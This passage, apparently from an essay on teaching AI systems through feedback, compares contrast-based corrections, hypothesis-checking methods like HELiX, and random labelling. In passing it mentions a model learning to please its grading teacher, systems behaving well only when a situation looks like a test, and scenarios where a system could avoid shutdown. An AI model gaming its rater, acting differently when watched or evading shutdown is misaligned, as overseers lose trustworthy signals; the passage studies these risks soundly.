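A critic can't correct a mistake that it shares with the learner. Mocha produces a contrast only when the language model and the learned pattern seem to disagree, so if both associate sisters with fear, the user never gets the chance to correct that association. The storytelling experiment raises a related problem, because the teacher that rewarded the stories also judged how much they had improved. On independent tests, the most experienced model improved at keeping track of objects in a text, from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent, but most of its other results hardly changed. The feedback clearly taught the model to write stories that this teacher rated more highly, but there is much less evidence that it became a better writer.

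A system could instead ask a person when the rules it still considers possible conflict, as Shah and colleagues discuss. Questions chosen to resolve such doubts helped the robot arm in Merker and colleagues' simulations. Xu and colleagues use a similar idea in their HELiX algorithm, in which a language model proposes several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, the system takes it. Otherwise it tries the action that looks most promising under any of them and learns from the result. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX did better than methods that followed a single line of reasoning or explored without first checking whether the hypotheses agreed on an action.

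The email assistant shows where this approach can fail. After the first contrast, it has four rules left. They conflict on whether to send a salary list to a colleague, so the assistant asks the user. If the user then wants to send a file of medical records, under all four rules the assistant should send it, so it doesn't ask, although the user would want to be asked. Adding more rules would reduce this risk but lead to more needless questions. Having a language model propose the rules doesn't remove the risk, because all its rules may leave out the same consideration.

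### Wider coverage with plain labels

The main alternative is to collect plain labels on a wider range of cases. Suppose 1 per cent of the company's messages contain salary lists, and 95 per cent of those go to an outside payroll firm. Then only one message in 2,000 is a salary list sent to a colleague. Reviewers would have to label about 6,000 random messages to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Somebody who suspected that the assistant was confusing salaries with outside recipients could write a contrast in a minute.

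But developers have to suspect a confusion before they can write contrasts for it. Random labels can reveal confusions that nobody thought of, provided they come up often enough, and the same 6,000 labels can test for all of them at once. Contrasts need far fewer labels for a known confusion, as Xue and colleagues found with over-refusal. The two methods work well together, because developers can use random checks to learn which contrasts to write.

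Developers could also cover more situations by inventing scenarios that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, such as a chance for the system to avoid being shut down. They would need to vary both the decision the system faces and the details that shouldn't matter, such as length, setting and tone. Otherwise the invented scenarios may resemble one another more than they resemble real use, and the system may learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test.

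When people can't judge the answers, random labels and invented scenarios can't separate "what is true" from "what a rater would accept". People can at least state the difference in a reason, such as "Tell us the truth even when we couldn't catch a mistake." If the system already understands truth, those words point to the right concept as no label could. However, developers still have to train the system to follow that instruction. If they reward answers that seem truthful to raters, the rewards will again fit both concepts.
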